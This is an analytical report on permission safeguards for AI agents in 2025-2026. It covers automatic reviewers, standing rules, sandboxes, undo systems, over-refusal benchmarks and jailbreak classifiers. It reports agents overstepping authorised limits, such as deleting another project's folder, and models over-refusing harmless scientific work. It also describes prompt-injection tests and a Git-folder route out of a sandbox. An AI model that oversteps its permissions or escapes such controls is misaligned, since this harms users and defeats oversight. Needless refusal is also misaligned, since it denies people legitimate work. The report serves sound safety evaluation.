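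*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) describes a test of this judgment that keeps the action identical and changes only whether the user has authorised it. For example, a customer service agent may issue a refund while it has permission, but not after someone has withdrawn that permission. The paper also warns that users who face repeated false denials may switch the reviewer off or grant broader permissions, so too high a false positive rate can let more harm through.

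### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that compared auto mode with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

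The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. It caught 800 that the tester had approved, while testers caught only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
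| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A split of 800 to 6 is too large to be explained by chance. The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. They refused only 5 percent of the commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. Auto mode and a tester together would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for auto mode alone.

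In the earlier example, the quick check flags about 19 of the 20 dangerous actions, along with 848 harmless ones. If people replaced the second check and caught 13.6 percent of the flagged dangerous actions, they would stop two or three, compared with about 17 for the second check.

Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with the length of the session. The testers' decline fits habituation and the three-week study in which people gradually stopped heeding warnings on their phones. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and someone who clicks quickly is more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when each command would appear. If it did not, part of the decline may have occurred because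 more of the testers at later prompts were quick clickers.

The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own at risk. People in the earlier study of a bank login were more careful when they used their own passwords, and programmers are probably more careful with their own files. But even if programmers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only about 41 percent.

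The testers' unfamiliarity with the project is a bigger problem. Priya knows which database holds real customer records and which branch a colleague is still using. A hired tester working on a project invented for the study lacks this information, and the reviewer often does too. The experiment used commands whose text alone showed they were dangerous, so it left out the cases where the owner's knowledge would help most.

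Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few dozen, the 89 percent depends on the reviewer's judgment of those few dozen, not of 1,053. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless prompts the testers refused or how many auto mode would have blocked. Those figures are needed to interpret the 89 percent, because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught 100 percent.

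Anthropic ran the study and published it in the announcement that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the result. The announcement also advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on, even though people caught 14 percent in the study and the automatic reviewer caught 89 percent. A plausible reason is that someone who has decided to check ten important commands pays more attention than someone answering the fiftieth routine prompt, but the experiment did not test this.

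### Real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

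These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people run 100,000 sessions in each mode and 63 in each group do serious harm. If the safety system flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are:

manual approval: 63 ÷ 1,000 = 6.3 percent

auto mode: 63 ÷ 2,625 = 2.4 percent

The two modes are equally dangerous in this example, and the gap comes entirely from how often the system flags each one. The real bias could instead make auto mode look worse than it is.

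People also choose the mode to suit the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's website, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production systems. If many people do this, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions because more of the work that can cause them is done there. Assigning users to a mode at random and counting the harm in all their sessions would avoid both problems.

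Gusto found that about 10 percent of its session transcripts included a block, which Vorwerck takes as evidence that auto mode does real work without slowing people down. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, the chance of at least one false block in a session with 26 harmless actions is:

1 − 0.996^26 ≈ 10 percent

Employees at Gusto say the blocks made sense to them. A company that has just started using automatic review may see more false alarms, because the reviewer at first trusts only the folder the agent is working in and the servers already linked to that project. Anthropic says the reviewer will block an upload to the company's own storage until someone adds that storage to the settings.

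Auto mode seems much more convenient than the previous default. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes, though the keen users who chose it may have been more productive anyway.

### What outside testers found

The first independent evaluation gave much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer. Many of the requests were vague, and there were always similar items close by that the user had not authorised the agent to touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, of which 142 were unauthorised. Auto mode stopped 27 of these, so its false negative rate was 81 percent.

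The formula from the first section, *s* × *u*, separates two causes. Here *u* is the share of unauthorised actions that the reviewer examined, which was 91 of 142. The other 51 were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode lets through without review. And *s* is the share of examined actions that it stopped, which was 27 of 91:

0.30 × 0.64 ≈ 0.19

Reviewing every edit would close the second gap but slow down ordinary programming, which consists mostly of such edits. At the same *s*, it would raise the share stopped to only 30 percent.

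Auto mode also blocked 20 percent of the authorised actions, or 32 percent of those it examined. When the requests concerned more important systems, it caught modestly more unauthorised actions, with false negatives falling from 88 to 75 percent, but it also blocked many more authorised ones, with false positives rising from 9 to 35 percent.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81 percent with Anthropic's 17 percent, because they deliberately chose hard cases while Anthropic used cases from real work. In their test, files in the project folder also stood in for live systems, so an edit did more damage than it would in most projects. They tested the April version with one model, and Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work. Nobody showed the same 253 actions to people, so we can't tell from the study whether prompts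 would have worked better. The study does show that the 89 percent for clearly dangerous commands does not carry over to vague requests.

Two other tests dealt with deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of them to improve the reviewer. The share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12 to 7 percent, and it also got better at catching attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

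Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 percent with no permission checks, so the result is limited evidence that the reviewer helps. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded in 19 percent of attempts when the model had full access and 5.8 percent when it had a sandbox and OpenAI's automatic reviewer. The test does not compare the two companies entirely fairly, because the testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

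The programmer Simon Willison wrote in August 2026 that he fully accepted that auto mode was better than constant prompts, but wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. Later that month, the security researcher Rehberger reported attacks that worked against auto mode in three or four out of five runs, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Five runs are too few to give a reliable success rate. But an attacker can keep looking for an attack that works, so a low average success rate across 72 fixed attacks offers little reassurance.

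### Other companies' reviewers

By late 2026 several competing products had automatic reviewers, which differed in what they examined and who heard about a block.

| Product | What the reviewer examines | What happens after a block | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Most actions except reading and edits in the project | The agent looks for another way; the user decides after repeated blocks | Yes |
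| Codex | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | The agent looks for another way or asks the user | No |
| Cursor | Actions that no rule allows and the sandbox cannot contain | The agent tries another way or asks the user | Yes |
| VS Code | Each action by a tool | The user decides | No |

In Codex, the reviewer checks only actions that would otherwise have prompted the user for approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this reviewer can see the results of earlier actions, unlike Claude Code's. It can therefore check where the agent got the name of a job, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written. Codex stops the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer examines it again and may still refuse.

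Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with the reviewer than without it. In their snapshot, only 3 of the 720 requests ended with a question to the user. The reviewer caught 90.3 percent of artificial cases of overreach. Claude Code's reviewer caught 83 percent of real cases, but the difference doesn't show that Codex's is better, because artificial cases may be easier to spot. Testers also misled Codex's reviewer into approving commands.

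Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* applies the user's standing rules, then the sandbox, so the reviewer handles only the remaining actions. Cursor says the reviewer blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and that about 7 percent of chats involve at least one interruption. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), the company made this mode the default by June 2026 but describes it as a best-effort guardrail, not a firm security boundary.

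Cursor moved people to automatic review through a pre-ticked box in its approval prompt. Someone who clicked "Run" to approve one command could therefore change the setting for all future work. This relied on people approving prompts without reading them closely, the habit that automatic review was supposed to make harmless. In *Run mode not respected*, a discussion on Cursor's forum, a member of staff conceded that the design was not clear enough about consent.

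Microsoft's code editor VS Code keeps manual approval as the default. In its optional "Assisted permissions" mode, a language model assesses each action, and the user decides about any that it does not approve. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* warns that the model can make mistakes. If the model had the error rates of Claude Code's reviewer in the earlier example, a user would see about 57 prompts for 10,000 actions, about 17 of them for dangerous actions. People may well pay more attention to prompts when nearly one in three matters. But they could also approve those 17 actions, which cannot happen as easily when the block goes back to the agent instead of the user.

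### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) reports that auto mode reached the Pro plan in May. It became available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though some saw one prompt asking whether to switch. Large companies and customers who used Claude through other cloud services still had to turn auto mode on themselves.

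By 12 November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions that run without a person present still started in manual mode, as did a special configuration for US health data. On 22 October, Anthropic had announced that most of its other Claude apps would make auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic also removed the extra charge for running the reviewer. Subscribers stopped paying it in August, and *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that companies and cloud customers did so on 19 September.

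In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who skipped all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for people who reviewed every action carefully. Now that auto mode is the default, people who review carefully have to opt out to keep their old protection. A programmer who would catch 95 percent of dangerous commands is slightly less protected by a reviewer that catches 89 percent, though the experiment suggests that few people are that careful.

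## Standing rules, isolation and undo for AI agents, 2025 to 2026

An automatic reviewer spares the user most decisions, but it or the user still has to judge each risky action as it comes up. Other designs try to reduce the number of these judgments. Users can write standing rules before the agent starts, or software can predict users' answers or reuse earlier ones. A sandbox can put sensitive files and unknown websites out of the agent's reach, and a file system can hold back the agent's changes until the user accepts them.

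### Rules written in advance

Most standing rules in coding agents refer to commands or folders, which are little help to someone who wants an agent to book a taxi. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested plain-language rules on 113 people who did not work in the software industry. Yan registered the design and main analyses before collecting data in August 2026, which makes it harder to select a favorable result afterwards.

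Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking the ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions to help with the trip budget. Participants used one of three designs:

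- Approval of every action: the participant allowed or denied all 18.
- Automatic review: a model had already let eight of the required actions through. It passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant.
- Standing rules: before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five actions fitted none of these categories and ran automatically.

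| | Approval of every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Standing rules cut prompts by about two fifths, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review, though that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for testing several hypotheses. People in all three groups allowed most required actions, so the groups that blocked more overreach were not simply refusing everything.

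The rules did not clearly save time either. Participants spent about 98 seconds answering prompts and 31 seconds setting up their rules, only 13 seconds less in total than people who approved every action. A difference that small could be due to chance. The saving should grow over a longer day, because people set up the rules only once.

Most of the rules decided nothing. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. The group faced 245 cases of overreach between them (35 people with seven each), which went as follows:

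| Rule | Cases | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |

Of the 148 cases that went ahead, participants approved 133 at a prompt. If they had refused prompts as often as the group asked to approve every action, they would have refused about 119 of the 199. Together with the 31 automatic blocks, that would have stopped 150 of the 245 cases, or 61 percent, about the same as with no rules. The weaker protection therefore came more from how people answered the prompts than from careless "allow" rules.

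It is less clear why they approved so much. The most cautious people may have written "never" rules, leaving more trusting people to answer the prompts. But this cannot explain the whole difference if the groups were otherwise alike. At the first group's approval rate of 40.3 percent, people would have approved about 99 of the 245 cases. Even if all 99 had been among the 199 that reached a prompt, the approval rate there would have been 50 percent, not 67. Perhaps people who have asked to be consulted feel that the safeguard has worked once the prompt appears, but Yan's data can't be used to test this.

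Choosing "ask" was reasonable in three of the four categories, because they contained both required actions and overreach. A "never" rule for spending money, for example, would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass. In the fourth category, private information, every action was overreach, so "never" would have blocked no useful work, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They did not know in advance what would come up that day and may have wanted to decide case by case.

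Participants sometimes approved actions that they had said, before the day began, the assistant should never take. They approved 24 of the 56 such cases that reached a prompt. Yet people with standing rules felt about as much in control as everyone else.

The study has several weaknesses. It took about 11 minutes, and nobody's money or messages were at stake. It used only four categories, so people might have committed more readily to narrower rules, such as a spending limit. The three designs also differed in several ways, so the results cannot show that writing one's own rules itself makes people less careful.

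Yan assigned participants at random only at first. The first 100 submissions gave 94 usable participants, of whom only 16 had standing rules, so Yan recruited more people directly into that group. These later participants did not create the result, because the gap among the original 94 was even larger, at 25.0 points. But if each person had an equal chance of each design, a group as small as 16 would occur well under 1 percent of the time. People with standing rules may have quit before finishing more often than other participants, in which case those who stayed were not a random sample.

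### Why people caught more here than in Anthropic's test

People who approved every action in Yan's study blocked 59.6 percent of overreach, while the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. The two studies differed in almost every way, including who took part, so these rates don't show that people outside software are four times as vigilant as professional testers.

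| | Yan | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| People | Not in the software industry | Professional testers |
| What they were there to do | Supervise an assistant | Work on code |
| What the prompt showed | A plain description, with the amount or recipient | A command |
| Prompts | 18 | More than 50 in some sessions |
| Unwanted requests | 7 of the 18 | One per session |
| Kind of request | Unrequested errands, purchases and data access | Clearly dangerous commands |

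The number of prompts explains only a little of the gap. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 percent of dangerous commands even early in their sessions, before they had much time to get tired. The share of unwanted requests probably matters more. Someone who has just refused a lounge pass has more reason to look closely at the next request than a tester who has seen only routine commands. Yan's participants had also answered eight questions about what they would let an assistant do, which must have made them think about permissions.

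In Yan's results, refusal rates depended heavily on the kind of action. People asked to approve every action refused a public post about their travels 79 percent of the time, but refused a call to the airport to confirm the flight only 12 percent of the time. A study with seven such phone calls would have produced a figure close to Anthropic's. Users can also refuse a $25 purchase simply because they don't want to spend $25, whereas to refuse a destructive command they have to work out what it does.

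Plain wording, the remaining factor, may well help, since a prompt that names the amount or the recipient gives the user information they need to decide. But neither study varied only the wording, so the two figures do not show how much it helps. A fair test would show one group of programmers the same dangerous actions, described as commands to half of them and as consequences to the other half.

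### Predicting and reusing earlier answers

If people won't commit in advance, software can try to infer what they want. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked about 200 people whether an assistant could share particular data with particular tools, such as a passport number with a travel booking service. People could answer yes or no, and choose whether to make the answer permanent or be asked again next time. They chose to be asked again in more than half of their answers, so Yan's participants were not unusual in avoiding a final decision.

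The researchers then built a predictor with two parts. The first part is a language model that uses the person's earlier answers, along with facts such as age and attitude to privacy. The second part finds people who gave similar answers and uses their decisions. The combined predictor got 85.1 percent of decisions right.

For comparison with that figure, a program that shared everything would have been right 69 percent of the time, because Wu and colleagues tested the predictor only on permanent answers, and 69 percent of those were yes. Such a program would also share every item that people wanted to keep private. The predictor was right 66.9 percent of the time when it had no past answers to go on, and 77.7 percent when it had answers to one to four earlier requests.

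Out of 1,000 such requests, people would want to allow about 693 and refuse 307. At the measured error rates, the predictor would wrongly refuse 14.8 percent of the 693, or about 103, and wrongly share data in 15.2 percent of the 307, or about 47. A user might put up with the refusals, but the disclosures would be hard to accept if they included a social security number.

The predictor can also act only when it is confident and leave other requests to the user. Its accuracy then rises to 94.4 percent, but it decides only 25.9 percent of requests. Of the 1,000, it would decide 259 with about 15 mistakes, and the user would still have to answer 741. Changing the confidence threshold can improve accuracy or convenience, but only by worsening the other.

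People's past answers may also be poor guides to what is good for them. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed some piece of data, they shared it about 78 percent of the time. A predictor trained on those answers will learn to overshare on their behalf.

### Approvals that stop at a boundary

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, which reuses an approval only for actions no riskier than the one the user approved. ConLeash compares what the agent reads, where the result goes, how sensitive the data are, and what the action does, such as reading or deleting.

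Suppose a salesman asks his agent to answer a customer's question about prices. When the agent tries to search for a price list, ConLeash offers him several options, from one file to the whole sales folder. If he picks the folder, later searches there run without a prompt, but ConLeash prompts him again when the agent tries to search all his personal files. He can also set a fixed limit in ordinary words, such as "never send files from outside this project to outsiders". ConLeash turns this into a formal rule that no later approval can override. The rule follows the data, so it would block an email containing a forbidden file even if the agent had compressed the file first.

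Yan's participants had to make rules for a whole category before seeing a single case, whereas ConLeash shows people a concrete request and lets them choose how far their answer should extend. That seems to make commitment easier. In a 16-person study, participants chose "always allow" in 46.3 percent of decisions with ConLeash but in only 13.3 percent with an ordinary prompt, where "always allow" would have approved every future use of the tool. Reused approvals covered 41.9 percent of the agent's actions, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash. Yan similarly recommends that when a user repeatedly approves messages to one person, the software suggest a rule for that person alone.

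On a benchmark of 984 action sequences, ConLeash allowed 98.3 percent of harmless actions and caught 99.4 percent of those that went beyond an approval or broke a fixed limit. However, a language model wrote the sequences, and the researchers derived the correct answers by simulating the same kind of consent process that ConLeash uses. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether ConLeash applies its own definition of a boundary consistently.

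A better test used 50 real sessions from six developers, in which the researchers found 291 actions that crossed a boundary. ConLeash detected 278 of them, or 95.5 percent, while Claude Code's auto mode stopped only six. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, and auto mode allowed it as an ordinary file operation. Li and colleagues point out that auto mode looks for dangerous actions, while ConLeash looks for actions the user has not approved. Many of the 285 crossings that auto mode allowed may have been harmless, and even welcome.

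Detecting a crossing also does no good unless the user reads the prompt. If people refused unwanted crossings as seldom as Yan's participants refused overreach under "ask" rules, about 33 percent of the time, the share stopped would be:

0.955 × 0.33 ≈ 0.32

The fixed limits avoid this weakness because they block without asking. ConLeash correctly applied 45 of the 48 limits that participants wrote, and failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". It can't yet express time limits, such as permission for today only. It is also slow for now, because the language model that classifies each action takes 4.7 seconds unless the software has already stored its answer. Checking the rules takes only about 8 milliseconds.

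### Sandboxes and the work they block

In a sandbox, the operating system limits what an agent can do, so protection does not depend on anyone's judgment of a particular action. The limits hold whatever the agent intends, even if an attacker has misled it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code. By default, commands can change files only in the folder where the agent is working. Their network traffic passes through a separate program, which asks the user before allowing a connection to a new site.

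An agent's network access and its ability to change files must both be restricted. With unrestricted network access, it could send out any secret it can read. If it could change files anywhere, it could tamper with the system and give itself network access.

Anthropic says that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that agents in the coding tool Cursor stop 40 percent less often in a sandbox than those without one. The two figures are not directly comparable, because each company measured its own product, with different users who have different habits. The starting points also matter, since a sandbox can remove more prompts from a product that would otherwise ask about everything.

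People don't necessarily answer more carefully when they get fewer prompts, either. In Yan's study, the two groups with about ten prompts refused less overreach when prompted than the group with 18. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the comparison is weak evidence about someone who goes from 500 prompts to 80.

Sandboxes are hard to use because ordinary work often needs something outside them. Haugland notes that many commands need unexpected privileges even for basic steps such as testing and building a program, and that a naive sandbox would break them. Early on, Cursor's agents would keep rerunning a blocked command without asking for more access. The company had to rewrite the error messages to show the agent which restriction had stopped it. In March 2026, Anthropic called sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

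Some users respond by switching the sandbox off, for much the same reason that hospital staff put cups over the sensors. In 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the sandbox did not fit the work. Sandboxes blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. Many products then offer to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, and the researchers found that repeated offers push users to disable it entirely.

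The editor Zed tries to narrow exceptions. According to Zed, its sandbox is on by default and blocks network requests and changes outside the project. An agent can request a temporary exception, and the prompt shows which privilege it wants and why. The agent can never request permission to change the folder where the version-control program Git keeps its records, because Git can run scripts from that folder outside the sandbox. Few users would realize that approving such a request would in effect let the agent escape the sandbox.

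Even a sandbox that stays on leaves some harm possible. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read, and that an agent can damage a project it has permission to change. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only commands. Claude Code's file tools and any outside tools the user has connected run directly on the computer unless the user puts the whole program inside a container or virtual machine.

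InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs because of failures along permitted network routes. An allowed website can still be used in unsafe ways. For example, an agent that is allowed to upload code to a file-sharing site could also upload a password to an attacker's account there.

The surest way to protect a secret is to keep it out of the sandbox. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent never holds the credential that gives access to the user's code. A separate program checks each request, for example that it changes only the agreed branch, and then adds the credential. This improves security without giving the user extra work, although engineers have to build the separate program for each service. Willison (2026) praised Anthropic for documenting its sandboxes in detail, and complained that makers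 of such products rarely do, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the products.

### Changes the user can undo

People can also let the agent act first and decide afterwards whether to keep the result. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system for Linux that stands between the agent and the real files. Suppose Priya's agent builds a program that includes a component an attacker has tampered with:

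1. The agent runs the build command without a prompt.
2. The component tries to read the key file with which Priya logs in to servers. YoloFS pauses the command and asks her about that file, and she refuses.
3. The component also rewrites one of Priya's settings files. YoloFS saves the new version in a separate store and leaves the original alone.
4. After the command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the changed files. The agent sees that a build should not touch those settings, and goes back to the previous snapshot.
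5. When the agent has finished, Priya looks through the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent cannot accept its own changes.

To do this, YoloFS keeps a map that links each file name to the original file, to a changed copy or to nothing. Deleting a file only removes it from the agent's view. A log records every change to the map, so YoloFS can rebuild any earlier state, and everyday work doesn't slow down as snapshots accumulate.

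The researchers tested this with 11 commands that looked routine but did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Some were short scripts the agent could have read to find the damage, and others were compiled programs with no source code to read. Without YoloFS, Claude Code triggered the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight, although nobody had told it to look for any.

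In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied a program's source code to another folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took this for a normal part of releasing software. YoloFS still held these changes back, so the user could have rejected them.

Zhong and colleagues count all 11 as harm prevented, but for those three this depends on a user reading the final list, and the test included no users. Someone who accepts everything at the end of a session is no safer than someone who approves every command. Users may review the final list more carefully, because it comes only once and shows what happened to the files, while a prompt shows only a command. Claude Code users do reject whole plans far more often than single actions. But a list of 200 changed files may tire people as quickly as 200 prompts. The test projects also had only 10 to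 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to spot.

Claude Code completed 99 percent of the 112 routine tasks with YoloFS and 98 percent without it, while the average number of interruptions fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. With YoloFS, it could work freely inside the project, and an approval for a file outside the project applied to every later command that touched that file. The count excludes the final review. Adding one review per task would raise the average to about 1.4, more than without YoloFS, so YoloFS reduces the total only in longer sessions, where one review covers many actions.

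Undo works only for changes that stay on the computer. In the reports of actual or demonstrated harm, 44 percent of the harmful operations overwrote files and 39 percent deleted them. A system like YoloFS could in principle reverse both. The remaining 17 percent leaked secrets. Priya can replace a stolen key, but the thief still has the files he copied with it. She also can't take back an email that someone has read or a payment that has gone to a fraudster, and YoloFS does not cover a database on another company's server. Of the seven kinds of overreach in Yan's study, only one, deleting an old timesheet, changes a file.

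Undo also depends on someone noticing the damage before accepting the changes. In reports that made clear what the user knew, 10 percent of users discovered the harm late and 8 percent remained unaware of it. YoloFS falls back on blocking reads of secrets or asking the user first, so a user who approves without looking can still give a key away.

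## Refusals, restricted access and workplace bans on AI, 2023 to 2026

Warnings, passkeys and permission prompts mainly protect the person who uses them. Priya does not want her AI agent to delete her files, so any effort the safeguard requires of her is only a drawback. A model's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent is meant to protect other people from the person asking. If that person is an attacker, the safeguard works because it is hard to get around.

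Nearly everyone who asks a model about chemistry is harmless, and the model often can't identify the exceptions. A safeguard that restrains its user should therefore be hard for attackers to get past and easy for everyone else to use, and a single usability score can't measure both. The right response to a workaround also differs. If hospital staff put cups over a sensor to stay logged in, the hospital should probably change the logout rule, but if a would-be poisoner gets past a refusal, the company should block the workaround.

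The false negative rate on harmful requests and the false positive rate on harmless ones describe refusals better than the formula from the first section, *s* × *u*. In that formula, *u* measures how often people use a safeguard as intended, but a refusal doesn't need their cooperation.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Over-refusal is when a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to tell someone with a frozen computer how to kill a process, which means stopping a program, because the question contains the word "kill". Researchers measure over-refusal by sending a model harmless requests and counting the refusals. They also need to test harmful requests, because a model that answers everything would score perfectly on the harmless ones.

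*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes the first test sets for measuring how often models refuse harmless requests. XSTest, from 2023, had 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories. OR-Bench, from 2024, had 80,000 prompts, and among the 32 models tested on it, the safer ones also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

Those sets no longer separate the best models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six current models came close to the best possible scores on them. The sets can still show whether an added safeguard makes a model refuse more harmless prompts. The method in *Constitutional adapters* (2026) for steering a model's behaviour while it runs raised such refusals by 10 to 18 percentage points on XSTest and a hard version of OR-Bench.

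Companies report that their models rarely refuse harmless requests in their own tests. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety* gives rates of 0.23 percent for Opus 4.5 and 0.05 percent for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5's refusals were mostly on topics such as chemical weapons and cybersecurity. In 2026 Anthropic said Opus 5 was among the recent models that over-refuse least. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. But there was still a trade-off in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, where Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and also over-refused more.

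Specialists can have a much worse time than these averages suggest. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The task stayed the same within each set, but the target was a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, or a toxin or other tightly regulated target. A separate group of 15 prompts openly asked for help with something harmful. The researchers sent each prompt five times to 19 models, whose refusal rates on the main set ranged from under 1 percent to about 95 percent. These are four of the models, with figures for the first three columns from Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* website:

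| Model | Harmless target | Dangerous germ | Toxin or similar | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% | 96% |
| GLM-5 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 73% |

It is unclear which of these models did best. The paper scores a model by subtracting its refusal rate in the first column from its rate in the third, which gives Sonnet 0.68 and Gemini 0.13. The website's scores appear to use the last column instead of the third, which reverses their order by raising Gemini to 0.92 and leaving Sonnet at 0.68. The disagreement is about whether a model ought to refuse the toxin prompts at all, which a benchmark can't settle by counting refusals. The prompts describe legitimate research, and a protein that binds to a toxin might be an antidote.

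All of the paper's authors work for one company, and they had already noticed that one provider refused routine tasks that another completed. That may have influenced which prompts they wrote. But another test also found many refusals of harmless biology. *BioFirewall* (2026) had models screen biological sequences for danger:

| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
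| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

The difference between Sonnet's and Opus's refusal rates on toxins is small enough to be due to chance, but the difference on harmless sequences is not. Sonnet therefore refused far more harmless work for little or no measurable gain. Even the refusals of toxins are not clearly successes, because the task was to identify dangerous sequences, and a model that refuses to examine a sequence has not identified it as dangerous.

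### From 44 percent of traffic to 0.05 percent

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that check conversations and block those they classify as harmful. Their training examples come from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to bypass a model's safeguards, and especially universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any question in a field.

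Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, 183 active participants failed to find a universal jailbreak. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far too strict to release. Later versions did much better:

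| Version | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computing cost | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | about 44% | high | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours |
| Improved method, same topics | about 1.74% | – | Fewer successes than against the prototype, in a retest of old attacks |
| Chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 23.7% | 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers |
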